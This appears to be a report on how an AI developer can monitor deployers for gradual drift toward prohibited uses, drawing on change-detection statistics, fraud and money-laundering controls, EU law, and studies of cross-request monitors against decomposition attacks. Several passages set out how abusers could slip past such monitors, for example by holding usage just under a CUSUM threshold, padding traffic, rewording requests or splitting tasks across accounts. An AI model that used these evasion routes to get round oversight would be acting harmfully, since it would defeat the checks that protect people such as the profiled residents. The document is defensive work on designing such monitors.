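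A CUSUM can still miss the drift. If it is set up to detect a jump of one standard deviation, it subtracts half a standard deviation from each day's gap before adding it to the total, so a gap of 0.375 standard deviations lowers the total. A CUSUM set up for a gap of 0.375 would raise the alarm after about 120 days, when the contractor's share would be about 8%, compared with a little over 3% at the alarm with a fixed baseline. If the contractor's use leveled off before then, the gap would disappear within 14 days and the new level would become the baseline.

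Exponentially weighted averages, which give recent days more weight but never drop older ones entirely, have the same weakness when they serve as the baseline. If each new day gets a weight of 10%, the baseline lags by ten days. A smaller weight widens the gap between the baseline and current data, but the monitor then takes longer to adjust to a legitimate change.

A moving baseline extends what counts as normal, as NASA's engineers did with O-ring erosion, but nobody at the developer has to approve each extension.

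### Four remedies

With a **frozen reference**, the developer compares each later day with a fixed record of early use. The gap grows for as long as the ramp continues, which makes the 27-day delay possible. But legitimate changes in use can also set off the alarm. If the city asks the contractor to write individual replies to residents, the share of requests naming someone will rise and stay high, and the alarm will keep returning until somebody approves a new reference.

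Requiring approval for a new reference can be an advantage, since a person must decide whether the new use is acceptable. But approving a series of small changes could allow the same gradual drift as a moving baseline. The developer can guard against this by showing the reviewer the original reference alongside the latest one.

The **two-window method** compares the last 14 days with an earlier 14-day window, leaving a gap between them. Adjacent windows are not much use because, on the slower ramp, their averages differ by 0.7 standard deviations, less than twice the standard error (the typical chance variation in such a difference). If the windows are 60 days apart, the difference grows to eight times the standard error. An alarm at 3.5 standard errors should give about one false alarm in 5,000 days, and its delay is 33 days. After a change, whether legitimate or towards a prohibited purpose,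 the alarm can keep sounding for up to 74 days and then stops even if nobody acts.

Comparing windows also works for signals more complicated than a count. Xie and colleagues describe a method that compares the latest block of data with blocks drawn from a stored reference. It measures how similar items are within each block and between the latest block and the reference blocks. These similarities should be about equal if requests from the two periods come from the same mix. The developer could apply this method to embeddings, the lists of numbers that Clio uses to represent the meaning of a conversation, to detect a change in subject that no set question covered. The alarm would not identify what had changed, so somebody would have to read the requests or their summaries.

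**Trend test.** The developer fits a straight line to the last 60 days and raises an alarm if the line rises more steeply than chance would explain. With a limit of 3.5 standard errors, the test takes about 31 days to detect the slower ramp. But many honest businesses also have upward trends. Use can rise steadily because a firm is growing, customers are gradually adopting a new feature, or a busy season is approaching, so this test probably raises the most alarms about legitimate growth. It also stops raising alarms once use levels off, even at 12%.

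**Fixed limit.** The developer decides in advance what share would be a concern, regardless of the deployer's history, and looks for evidence that the actual share has exceeded that limit. E-detectors suit this approach because they allow any variation below the limit, so legitimate changes there cause no alarm. If the limit is 3%, the slower ramp takes 20 days to reach it and about 27 more to produce enough evidence, 47 in all. However, a deployer whose legitimate work is above the limit will trigger the alarm permanently. Someone also has to justify the limit, and usage policies rarely specify one.

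The table compares the methods on the slower ramp. The delays assume independent daily counts and a target of about one false alarm in 5,000 days.

| Method | Delay | After a legitimate change to a new level |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | 27 days | Alarms continue until someone approves a new reference |
| Trend over 60 days | 31 days | Alarms for up to 60 days |
| Two windows, 60 days apart | 33 days | Alarms for up to 74 days |
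| Fixed limit of 3% | 47 days | No alarm unless the share stays above 3% |
| Moving 14-day baseline | About 120 days, with a specially adjusted CUSUM | Accepts the new level after 14 days |

The first four delays are too similar to be a good basis for choosing a method. How each method behaves after an honest change matters more, because honest changes are probably far more common than drift towards a prohibited purpose. A frozen reference seems best for the few signals closest to a ban, such as profiles of named people, where a human decision about each new level is worth the effort. For general changes in the mix of work, two windows would waste less of the reviewers' time. A moving baseline is still useful for catching stolen keys, where the change is abrupt and the developer wants to know within a day or two.

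Shin and colleagues point to e-detectors that compare two streams of data and raise an alarm only when the streams begin to differ, which helps avoid alarms about changes that affect every deployer at once. The developer could use one to compare the contractor's requests with those of similar firms, but the method assumes that the streams start out alike.

### Assumptions that request data break

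All these delays are optimistic, because they were calculated as if each sampled request or each day were an independent draw from a known distribution. Real requests often arrive in related batches. Suppose the contractor's share is still 2%, but the names come from jobs that each send fifty requests in quick succession about the same few residents. There are normally four such jobs a week, and about five requests from each end up in the sample. A week with ten jobs, perhaps because of an approaching deadline, would raise the CUSUM total by about 15, enough for an alarm. By a rough calculation, this batching would cause a false alarm every few months instead of at most one in 5,000 days.

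E-detectors also have this problem, even though they don't require independence. They require that the chance of a hit, given everything that came before, never exceeds the limit, and in the middle of such a job the next request is very likely to be a hit. The developer could treat each day's share as a single observation, using a version of the method that Shin and colleagues provide. Batches within a day would then cause no problem, but a job lasting several days still might. The developer could also count distinct people instead of requests, so that fifty requests about one resident count once.

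Dependence also makes the average run length less reliable. Liang and colleagues warn that a long average time to a false alarm does not then guarantee a low probability of one in any given period. For example, a rule might raise a false alarm in the first month for one deployer in three and almost never for the rest. The average could then be many years, even though the developer would be investigating a third of its new customers in their first month. Liang and colleagues suggest limiting the probability of a false alarm within a set period instead.

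The baseline is an estimate. In one week's sample of 1,000 requests, a true share of 2% gives about 20 hits, but 12 is quite possible. A developer that used a week with 12 hits as its reference would set the baseline at 1.2% and look for a doubling to 2.4%. The contractor's ordinary 2% would then fit the 2.4% rate better than the baseline, and CUSUM would raise a false alarm after about 37 days. A longer baseline period reduces the error and captures more of the seasonal variation, but it delays the start of monitoring, and if the drift has already begun, the baseline will include some of it.

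Deliberate abusers can exploit the method as well as its assumptions. The false-alarm guarantee of an e-detector holds even if an adversary chooses when to change after seeing the data, but there is no comparable guarantee about the delay before detection. Someone who knew that the CUSUM does not tend to rise when the share is below 2.9% could raise the share from 2% to 2.8% and stay there. At 2,000 requests a day, this would add 16 requests about private people every day, with little risk of an alarm. GLR would detect the change after roughly two months.

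An abuser could also hide the change by padding its traffic with other requests. In week 26 the contractor sends 240 requests a day about named people, so it would have to send 12,000 requests a day in total, most of them padding, to bring their share back to 2%. An organisation that had drifted without noticing would have no reason to do this. The developer can make padding useless by tracking the estimated number of requests about named people as well as their share, although the number also rises when an honest business gets more work.

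## How many alarms would be false, and how should a developer respond to one?

Even a CUSUM threshold that allows only one false alarm per deployer in 5,000 days would give a developer with 10,000 deployers two false alarms a day, or 180 in 90 days. Suppose 20 of the deployers are drifting towards a prohibited purpose, and the monitor catches 18 of them in those 90 days. Then 18 of the 198 alarms, or 9%, would be correct.

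*Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002), a review of the methods that banks and phone companies use, gives an example with the same result. In it, an imaginary system correctly classifies 99% of legitimate records and 99% of fraudulent ones. If one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about 9 of every 100 records the system flags will be fraudulent. The base-rate fallacy is the easy mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forgetting how rare the offence is. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a monitor is useful, since one that never raised an alarm would still classify about 99.8% of the developer's customers correctly.

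Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting computer break-ins. The same is true here. Catching all 20 drifting deployers instead of 18 would raise the share of alarms that are right from 9% to 10%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 17%.

The figure of 20 drifting deployers is invented, and nobody knows the real one. At the same detection rate, half the alarms would be correct if 200 deployers were drifting, but only 1% would be if two were.

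### What a second check adds

Suppose the developer passes every alarm to a second, independent check, which confirms 90% of the alarms about drifting deployers and 5% of the false alarms. About 16 drifting deployers and 9 others remain, so 64% of the confirmed alarms are correct. The second check also causes the developer to miss two more drifting deployers.

This is still too optimistic because it counts only the 180 false alarms that come from chance. Alarms about legitimate changes are false too. If one deployer in twenty legitimately changes its work enough in 90 days to set off the monitor, that adds 500 false alarms.

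| | Drifting deployers | Other deployers | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alarms only | 18 | 180 | 9% |
| After the second check | 16 | 9 | 64% |
| With 500 honest changes | 18 | 680 | 3% |
| After the second check | 16 | 34 | 32% |

Alarms caused by chance are fairly easy to remove. A higher threshold would cut them from 180 to 18 and delay detection by only a day or two. Another option is to wait for a second alarm before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting time, because acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the system useless. A developer could similarly reset the CUSUM total to zero after an alarm and wait up to 30 days to see whether the alarm goes off again. Chance would set it off again for about one of the 180 deployers, while a lasting rise from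 2% to 4% would set it off again in about nine days.

Neither method removes the 500 legitimate changes, because those also persist. Somebody has to find out what the requests are for to tell these changes from the 18.

The second check also has to make its mistakes for different reasons than the first. If a classifier wrongly flags CVs, as Anthropic's often did, a second check that used the same classifier would confirm the mistake. If half of the 180 chance alarms came from errors that both checks made, 15% of confirmed alarms would be right instead of 64%. A comparison with the declared purpose, or a person reading a sample of requests, is more likely to catch such errors than another statistic computed from the same labels.

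### What fraud analysts do

Fraud analysts use statistics to choose which cases to investigate, not to settle them. Bolton and Hand describe the result of an analysis as a suspicion score, which shows only that an account is unusual or resembles past frauds. The bank ranks its accounts by score and investigates from the top down, as far as its resources allow. A developer that did the same would have a predictable workload. But if it ranked deployers by the population stability index, a contractor that took on more translation would rank above one that had started profiling protest organisers. The developer would therefore need to give more weight to the signals most closely tied to the uses it bans.

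Break-point analysis, a fraud detection method, looks for sudden changes by comparing an account's latest transactions with those just before them. Bolton and Hand note that a customer's cumulative card spending tends to follow a nearly straight line, so a jump or a change of slope is worth investigating. Some customers use one card for petrol and another for groceries, which makes an unusual purchase on either easier to notice. Similarly, a deployer's drift would be easier to see if it used a separate API key for each product. If the contractor had a key only for road complaints, a list of people who complained about marches would stand out under that key.

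In peer-group analysis, a bank finds accounts that have behaved similarly so far, expects them to keep doing so, and flags any account that departs strongly from its group (Weston, Hand and colleagues, 2017, *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*). Because the groups are based on behaviour, a developer using this method would not have to decide which industry the contractor belongs to. It could pick the thirty deployers whose signals had tracked the contractor's most closely in its first two months. If all of them handled more complaints about marches in spring, the method would raise no alarm, so some of the 500 honest changes would not be flagged.

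These methods are least useful for detecting slow drift. A thief with a stolen card usually spends as much as possible before the owner notices, so most card monitoring looks for abrupt change. Bolton and Hand treat gradual change as a source of false alarms, because legitimate customers also change their habits over time, and they suggest updating the models to keep up. A drift monitor that did this would have the weakness of a moving baseline. They also report a refinement that leaves very suspicious records out of the update. This protects the baseline from a thief, but not from the contractor's drift, because no single day of it looks very suspicious.

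### Linked accounts and missing labels

In telecommunications, a fraudster whose phone account is cut off will often call the same numbers from a new one, so investigators can use the pattern of calls to identify who is behind it, a method called link analysis. A developer could similarly look for new accounts that reuse a banned customer's system prompts or ask about the same people. This mainly helps against deliberate abusers. An organisation that has drifted by accident has no reason to open a second account under another name, although its departments may have several accounts for ordinary reasons. Links can also be misleading, since many honest firms copy the same template or buy access through the same reseller.

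Fraud models learn from past cases labeled as fraudulent or legitimate. Card fraud is discovered fairly early, but money laundering can take years to establish, and some is never discovered. Undetected fraud stays in the records labeled as legitimate.

The contractor's case would be worse. A cardholder can spot a strange charge on a bill, but J. Marsh can't complain about a file she doesn't know exists. The frozen-reference method would also raise its alarm in about week 4, when the contractor has sent only a few requests that name residents and hasn't yet compiled any profiles, so a reviewer would reasonably record a false alarm. If the developer later trained a classifier on decisions like this, it would learn to ignore the early signs of drift.

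Random audits of deployers that caused no alarm would give only limited assurance that few of them were drifting. If staff audited 300 and found no drift, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of all such deployers were drifting, which could still be nearly 100.

### Deposits just under $10,000

Anti-money-laundering rules address a problem very similar to decomposition. US banks must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Treasury set that limit in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. Criminals responded by splitting large sums into deposits below the limit, a practice called structuring. In 1987, the Treasury began requiring banks to add up a customer's transactions each day if they know that the same person is behind them.

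Adding up deposits does not catch someone who deposits $9,000 every Monday, so the law also forbids structuring. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), from the Treasury's financial-crime unit and the bank regulators, structuring can involve any amount, at any number of banks, on any number of days, if the person's purpose is to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule. Deposits close to $10,000 are therefore not enough on their own to require a suspicious activity report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer arranged them to evade the rule. A restaurant that takes in about $9,500 a night can deposit it every morning without breaking the law.

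Banks thus file one kind of report that depends only on an amount and implies no wrongdoing, and another that requires a judgement about purpose. A developer could copy both. It might automatically log every deployer that keeps repeated notes on more than ten private people, and have a person review only those whose requests suggest a reason for concern. It could also forbid customers from splitting up work to avoid its monitoring, so that doing so would be a breach even if the developer couldn't prove what the work was ultimately for. But software engineers routinely break jobs into small requests because models often handle them better, so the developer would still have to show that a customer had done it to avoid monitoring.

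Launderers have adapted despite the law. Bolton and Hand admit to the "pessimistic perspective that only the incompetent money launderers are detected". Such adaptation is less of a worry when drift is unplanned.

### How many bank alerts prove useful?

The best public figures come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute's survey of nineteen large US banks. In 2017 the banks' staff reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, about one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that tracked whether law enforcement followed up, the median follow-up rate was 4% of reports. If that rate applied to all the reports, roughly one alert in 600 would have led to a follow-up. Among banks that recorded the type of activity, 18% of alerts concerned structuring.

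The institute represents banks and would like lighter rules. "Followed up" is also a narrow test, because an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank. GAO measured access instead, and found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed between 2014 and 2023.

Other figures make the system look much better. CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* reports that the main subject had at least one such filing in almost 89% of the US tax agency's criminal investigations in fiscal 2025, and that 11.7% of the investigations began with a filing. The 89% is the share of cases in which a report exists, so it can be high even if few reports are ever used. Similarly, the developer's imaginary monitor catches 90% of drifting deployers, although only 9% of its alarms are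 right. The law firm Orrick (2026), citing a letter by two members of Congress, gives totals of about 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports for 2025. With that many reports, it would be surprising if most suspects did not appear in one.

Banks file so many reports partly because of their incentives. Baer (2017), testifying to Congress on behalf of the banking industry, said that compliance officers had strong reasons to file as many reports as possible. A "defensive" report protects the bank if the customer turns out to be a criminal, but nobody measures whether the report was useful. At the time, banks filed almost two million suspicious activity reports a year, fewer than half as many as in 2025. Baer had an interest in making this argument, but others have described the same lack of feedback. According to Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More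 Effective*, reviewers mostly judge a report by what they can see when the bank files it, such as clear writing and correctly ticked boxes. In a separate report, GAO called for a consistent way to track the results of US efforts against illicit finance.

A developer could end up in the same position if its managers punished staff for every missed case and never for a needless investigation. It could track how many alarms led to a confirmed breach, a changed agreement or nothing, and stop using signals that almost always led to nothing.

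Investigations also take time. A Bank Policy Institute survey found that a suspicious activity report takes 21.41 hours on average, ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. If each alarm took that long, 198 alarms in 90 days would occupy about eight full-time staff, and including the 500 honest changes would raise that to nearly thirty. A developer would need a much quicker first step for most alarms.

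### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks must verify who their customers are, but a developer may know only a deployer's email address and payment card, or less if the deployer buys access through a cloud company or a reseller. So the developer may be unable to tell whether two accounts belong to the same city.

Money also has a common unit, so a bank can add two deposits of $6,000 without knowing anything else about them. Requests are harder to total because forty notes to residents about their potholes may matter less than one paragraph on where J. Marsh will be on Saturday. The developer's classifier also has to group the requests that belong in the same total.

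Victims of card fraud usually report their losses, which gives banks confirmed cases to learn from. Developers rarely get such confirmation. Money laundering is a closer comparison because it also lacks an obvious victim who complains, so the poor figures from money-laundering controls are probably a more realistic guide than the good results card companies can achieve.

The developer has two advantages over a bank. It sees requests, which may describe the task and occasionally the reason for it, whereas a bank sees an amount and two account numbers. The developer is also generally free to tell the deployer what it has noticed and ask about it, while a bank that files a suspicious activity report must not tell the customer.

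### A graded response

When only 9% of alarms are right, suspending every deployer that causes one would shut off ten innocent customers for each drifting one. Asking them all a question might still be worthwhile. If a step brings a benefit B when the alarm is right and does damage C when it is wrong, the developer should take it when the probability *p* that the alarm is right satisfies

*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × C, which means *p* > C / (B + C)

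A polite question might prevent twenty times as much damage at a guilty deployer (B) as it does to an innocent one (C), so asking it is justified if the probability of guilt is above about 5%. For a suspension that does nine times as much damage to an innocent deployer as it prevents at a guilty one, the probability has to exceed 90%. These ratios are invented, but they show why different steps need different amounts of evidence. The table lists five steps and the harm each causes if the deployer has done nothing wrong.

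| Step | Evidence needed | Cost of an error to the deployer | Cost of an error to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the data | One alarm | Some loss of privacy if staff read its requests | Staff time |
| Ask the deployer | A change that survives the recheck | Time to reply, and perhaps offence | Some goodwill |
| Amend the agreed purpose | An explanation that fits the requests | Tighter terms than its work requires | Negotiation, and a record that is wrong |
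| Limit access | Requests that a reviewer judges to breach the policy, or no credible answer | One task or product stops | Lost revenue and a dispute |
| Suspend | A confirmed breach that limits cannot contain, or an urgent danger | All work that depends on the model stops | A lost customer, and possibly a legal claim |

Doing too little also causes harm, mostly to people like J. Marsh, who has no contract with either company. A developer that counted only its own losses and its customer's would set the threshold too high.

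The developer first rechecks the data for ordinary explanations, such as a change in the classifier, a single batch of fifty requests that caused the alarm, or a simultaneous change among similar deployers. It can automate much of this, which keeps the time spent per alarm far below 21 hours. It should also consider whether someone has stolen the key. If the contractor's share jumped from 2% to 12% overnight and the requests came from an unfamiliar network, the developer should suspend the key at once and call the contractor. A mistaken suspension would mean a few hours' lost work and a replacement key.

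The developer can ask the deployer a specific question, such as "Requests that name a private person have risen from 2% to 3.5% of your traffic since January. What are they for?" A deployer that didn't plan the drift will probably answer honestly, but one that deliberately split up a forbidden task will have a cover story ready, and the question will reveal what the developer measures. Bolton and Hand warn that implying suspicion of an innocent customer damages the relationship. To avoid this, the developer could ask every deployer to confirm its purpose once a year, and send the same form early to those that cause an alarm.

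If an alarm reveals a new but permitted use, the developer and the deployer can amend the agreed purpose. In week 4, for example, the contractor might truthfully reply that the city now wants individual answers to residents, which is permitted. The two sides could then add "replying to individual complaints, without keeping records on the people who make them" to the declared purpose. The alarm would have been useful even though there was no breach. The list of repeat complainants in week 13 would be a reason to ask again, and the profiles in week 26 would plainly contradict the agreement. As with a new reference, whoever approves an amendment should see the original purpose as well as the latest version.

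The developer might limit access by blocking requests for profiles of named people while letting the contractor continue to summarise complaints. A statistic alone doesn't justify this, so a reviewer should first read the relevant requests and be able to cite the rule they breach. Not answering the earlier question is some evidence against the contractor, but a small firm may simply have missed the email.

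If the contractor kept compiling profiles by rewording its requests, limits would no longer be enough and the developer should **suspend** its access. Suspension would also stop the pothole summaries, so residents with no connection to the marches would wait longer for repairs. The developer should therefore give the contractor notice and a chance to reply first, unless waiting would put somebody in danger.

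### Appeals

A deployer can contest a decision only if it knows the reasons. A developer could adapt a procedure from the EU's AI Act, although that procedure governs how the European Commission's AI Office treats companies rather than how companies treat their customers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, sets out the steps. Before the AI Office finds that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. The company can see the file, apart from confidential and internal documents, and may offer binding commitments. The office can reopen a case closed on the basis of such commitments if the company breaks them, the facts change materially, or the office relied on incomplete or misleading information.

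In a developer's version, the contractor would receive its own flagged requests, the rule and the proposed limit. The developer could keep its alarm thresholds secret. Someone who had not made the original decision would hear the appeal, with a deadline so that an innocent firm would not lose its clients while it waited. For comparison, US banks generally have 30 days from first detecting suspicious facts to file a report, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect.

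Successful appeals would also supply labels by showing which alarms were false. They can't reveal cases the monitor missed, because a deployer that was never limited has nothing to appeal.

### What the law requires

The bank rules do not apply to AI developers. The AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to watch for drift, but mainly in systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in policing, border control and credit scoring. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main requirements. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

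The Act's main monitoring duty falls on the provider, its term for whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under their own name. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and review experience from actual use to see whether anything needs correcting, which is called post-market monitoring. They must also report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The start date for these duties is less clear than for the other rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists both duties as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in some regulated products, two years before the Parliament's date for high-risk rules on such products.

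The provider of a high-risk system is often not the company that trained the model. If the contractor sold the city a complaints system under its own name, the contractor would be the provider under the Act and the city would be the deployer. The contractor would then have the duty to monitor the system, even though it is the firm whose use of the model drifts in the example. None of these provisions requires the model's developer to track each customer's purpose over time.

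Drift can also change a company's legal position. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the obligations of a provider. A tool for summarising complaints is probably not high-risk, but it might become so if the police used it to assess whether particular people were likely to commit offences. A company could take on these obligations without anyone there realising it. The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would not have applied to the surveillance that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about.

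The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use and monitor how the system operates. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must in most cases also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use such a system. The assessment describes what they will use the system for, how often, and who is likely to be affected. They must send the results to the national authority, and must update the assessment if they consider that any of these details has changed.

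That is close to a declared purpose that the deployer must keep current, and the document could be useful for a developer to ask for. But deployers only have to update it when they think something has changed. The officials in the example thought they were preparing for meetings, so they probably wouldn't have updated the assessment.

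## How well do monitors that link requests work in tests?

The officials in the example probably wouldn't report a change they hadn't noticed, so the developer would depend on its own monitor. Researchers usually test cross-request monitors by hiding deliberate attacks among harmless requests, then counting how many attacks the monitor catches and how much harmless work it interrupts. Nearly all the results below are therefore about deliberate misuse, and applying them to unplanned drift requires a separate argument.

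### One user's most suspicious requests

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that judges each user by their most suspicious prompts. A classifier scores every prompt for harmfulness, and the monitor stores the highest-scoring ones, up to 30 from histories of 10 to 400 prompts. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the stored prompts together, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless. The monitor refuses all further requests from users labeled harmful.

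The harmful users sent parts of biology and computer-security questions that leading models refuse to answer. The harmless users sent parts of similar questions that models answer freely, so a monitor could not identify the harmful users by topic alone.

The researchers scored the monitors by AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, scored 0.60 when it judged prompts one at a time. Training it on examples of these attacks raised its score to 0.76, and letting it also read the stored prompts together raised it to 0.79. Llama 3, a larger general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters, gained much more from the stored prompts, rising from 0.71 to 0.86. At 0.86, the monitor still ranks a harmless user above a harmful one in about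 one pair out of seven.

A simpler monitor that read only the latest prompts did well when about half of them were harmful, but failed when harmless prompts had displaced the harmful ones. The monitor that used a stored record did better, although enough harmless prompts still raised its false-alarm rate considerably. A drifting organisation dilutes its record in this way without trying to. In week 26, for example, 88% of the contractor's requests are still ordinary work on complaints.

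The test also did not simulate the passage of time. The researchers drew each user's history at random from a fixed mix, so nobody's use changed, and the stored prompts have no dates. The histories were also much shorter than the contractor's, which would contain 260,000 requests after 26 weeks. Storing 30 prompts would keep only the most suspicious one in 8,700 of those requests, compared with one in 13 in the longest histories tested. Any honest customer of the contractor's size has probably sent 30 requests that look bad out of context. A developer could start a new record every week and compare recent weeks with early ones, but Brown and colleagues did not test this.

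### Comparing requests with a declared scope

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) comes closer to the idea of a declared purpose. Each of its 54 scenarios gives an AI agent a written scope, such as answering customers' questions about products and orders, and a few firm prohibitions, such as one against sharing credentials. In 26 scenarios, an attack spreads over 22 to 40 sessions. Another 14 contain only ordinary work, and the other 14 contain legitimate work that resembles an attack.

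Azarafrooz tested three monitors that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but gave it different material to read. One judged each session alone, one read the complete log, and one read a buffer of up to 50 messages that a separate program had ranked as the most unusual. Azarafrooz then repeated the test after another model had reworded the suspicious sessions so that fewer stood out individually.

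| What the monitor read | Attacks caught | Attacks caught after rewording | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on work resembling an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The complete log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A buffer of 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The complete log did worse than the buffer even though it contained everything the buffer did. It never filled more than 15% of the model's context window, so lack of room was not the cause. Azarafrooz's explanation is that the harmless messages made the others harder to notice. In six of the reworded scenarios, the monitor with the complete log missed an attack that the session-by-session monitor still caught, which is a good reason to keep per-request checks running alongside any cross-request monitor.

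Azarafrooz asks readers to treat every number as directional, which is right given so few scenarios. Catching 19 of 26 attacks is consistent with a true rate from 54% to 86%, and catching 14 of 26 with a rate from 35% to 71%. The scenarios are synthetic, and every monitor ran on the same company's model.

The last column matters most for drift, because honest changes in a deployer's work will probably cause most false alarms. The best monitor raised an alarm in three of the 14 hard cases, and its true rate could be from 8% to 48%. The declared scopes were also easier to apply than the contractor's would be, because a ban on executing trades has little ambiguity.

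### Clusters of requests from many accounts

A record kept for each user is little help against someone who spreads a task over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that at modest false-alarm rates a per-request monitor caught only about 20% of cyberattacks of this kind. They built a monitor that looks for related requests across all accounts:

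1. A per-request monitor gives each new request, together with its conversation so far, a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system converts the text into an embedding and assigns it to the nearest cluster of similar earlier requests. If no cluster is close enough, it starts a new one.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries. The system escalates the request if it scores high by itself, or if the cluster already holds several moderately suspicious entries whose scores add up to more than a threshold.
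4. After an escalation, a language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries and decides whether to refuse it.

The system compares a new request with the centre of each cluster instead of with every earlier request, which keeps the first three steps fast. The fourth step is slow, but few requests reach it, so the added delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

The researchers hid attacks in records of work done by coding and web-browsing agents, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The comparison monitor used the same language model but judged each conversation alone.

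| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | Each conversation alone | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Clustering | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Each conversation alone | 55% | 1.5% |

The clustering monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. At a more sensitive setting in the larger stream, it caught 85% of them and needed 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the other monitor. It refused 4.3% of harmless conversations at that setting, while the other monitor would have had to refuse 9% to catch as many attacks.

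Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as the harmless background grows very large. The table doesn't show this directly, because the results for the two streams are at different false-alarm rates. The narrowing matters because a real background would be much larger than the one in either stream. If all 20 drifting deployers in the earlier example of 10,000 had reached the contractor's week-26 pattern, their requests about named people would be about one in 4,200 of all requests.

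Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters, and made more than 100,000 attempts. Their attempts showed that related requests could land in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that doubtful entries stayed in a cluster too long, which caused false alarms. The final version checks several nearby clusters and shows the language model only the most suspicious entries. The exercise did not simulate a customer whose use changed over the two months.

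The monitor in the exercise flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, which is promising for detecting drift. Longer conversations helped only at first. If the contractor's staff write profiles from a template, their requests will be repetitive, which helps clustering. However, clustering across all accounts would group the profiles with briefings that honest firms write about councillors and business contacts. For a known customer, clustering requests within its own account would probably work better, but the exercise did not test this.

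### Why linking matters so much

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on a stream of anonymous requests from different users, with only the text available. A monitor designed to follow one user's history refused more than 10% of the harmless requests in this stream, probably because it was treating requests from different users as one history.

The researchers' own system, TwinGate, uses two small models to compare each request with earlier requests from all users. If the first model finds that a request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, the second model, trained on thousands of forbidden tasks split into parts, estimates whether the request belongs to the same forbidden task as an earlier one. If so, TwinGate refuses it. TwinGate interrupted 77% of forbidden tasks while refusing fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On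 average, it first interrupted a task at about the third request.

In a single session, by contrast, every relevant request is already in one place. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) tested a monitor for image generators, which users can ask for a hateful story one harmless-looking panel at a time. The monitor read all the prompts so far and caught 97.3% of hateful stories, while wrongly stopping 1.8% of harmless ones. When the story started from a picture that the user supplied, a version that also read images caught 92.6% with no false alarms. These results show how well a monitor can work when it doesn't have to link requests itself, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison with TwinGate.

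Sun and colleagues retested TwinGate and other monitors in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They concluded that if a developer cannot link requests to one party, a monitor that reads only requests cannot provide strong protection without often refusing ordinary users.

Requests are easier to link when the deployer is identified and under contract, because they all arrive under keys that the developer issued to that firm. Sun and colleagues list several things that would lift their limit, including reliable linking, payment, reputation and narrowly defined permissions, and a contract can provide all of these. A second account under another name would require another contract. The developer still can't see all of the deployer's requests if the deployer buys access through a reseller or also uses a rival's model.

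Monitors can also link too many requests. Suppose the city runs a public chatbot whose 5,000 users all send requests through one account. A monitor that treats the account as one person might combine unrelated questions from several residents into a plan that none of them has, or blame the city for one resident's misuse. The developer could reduce this problem by asking deployers to label each request with an anonymous code for the end user. It would then judge end users by their own requests and the deployer by how the overall mix of requests changes.

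### From refused requests to alarms about deployers

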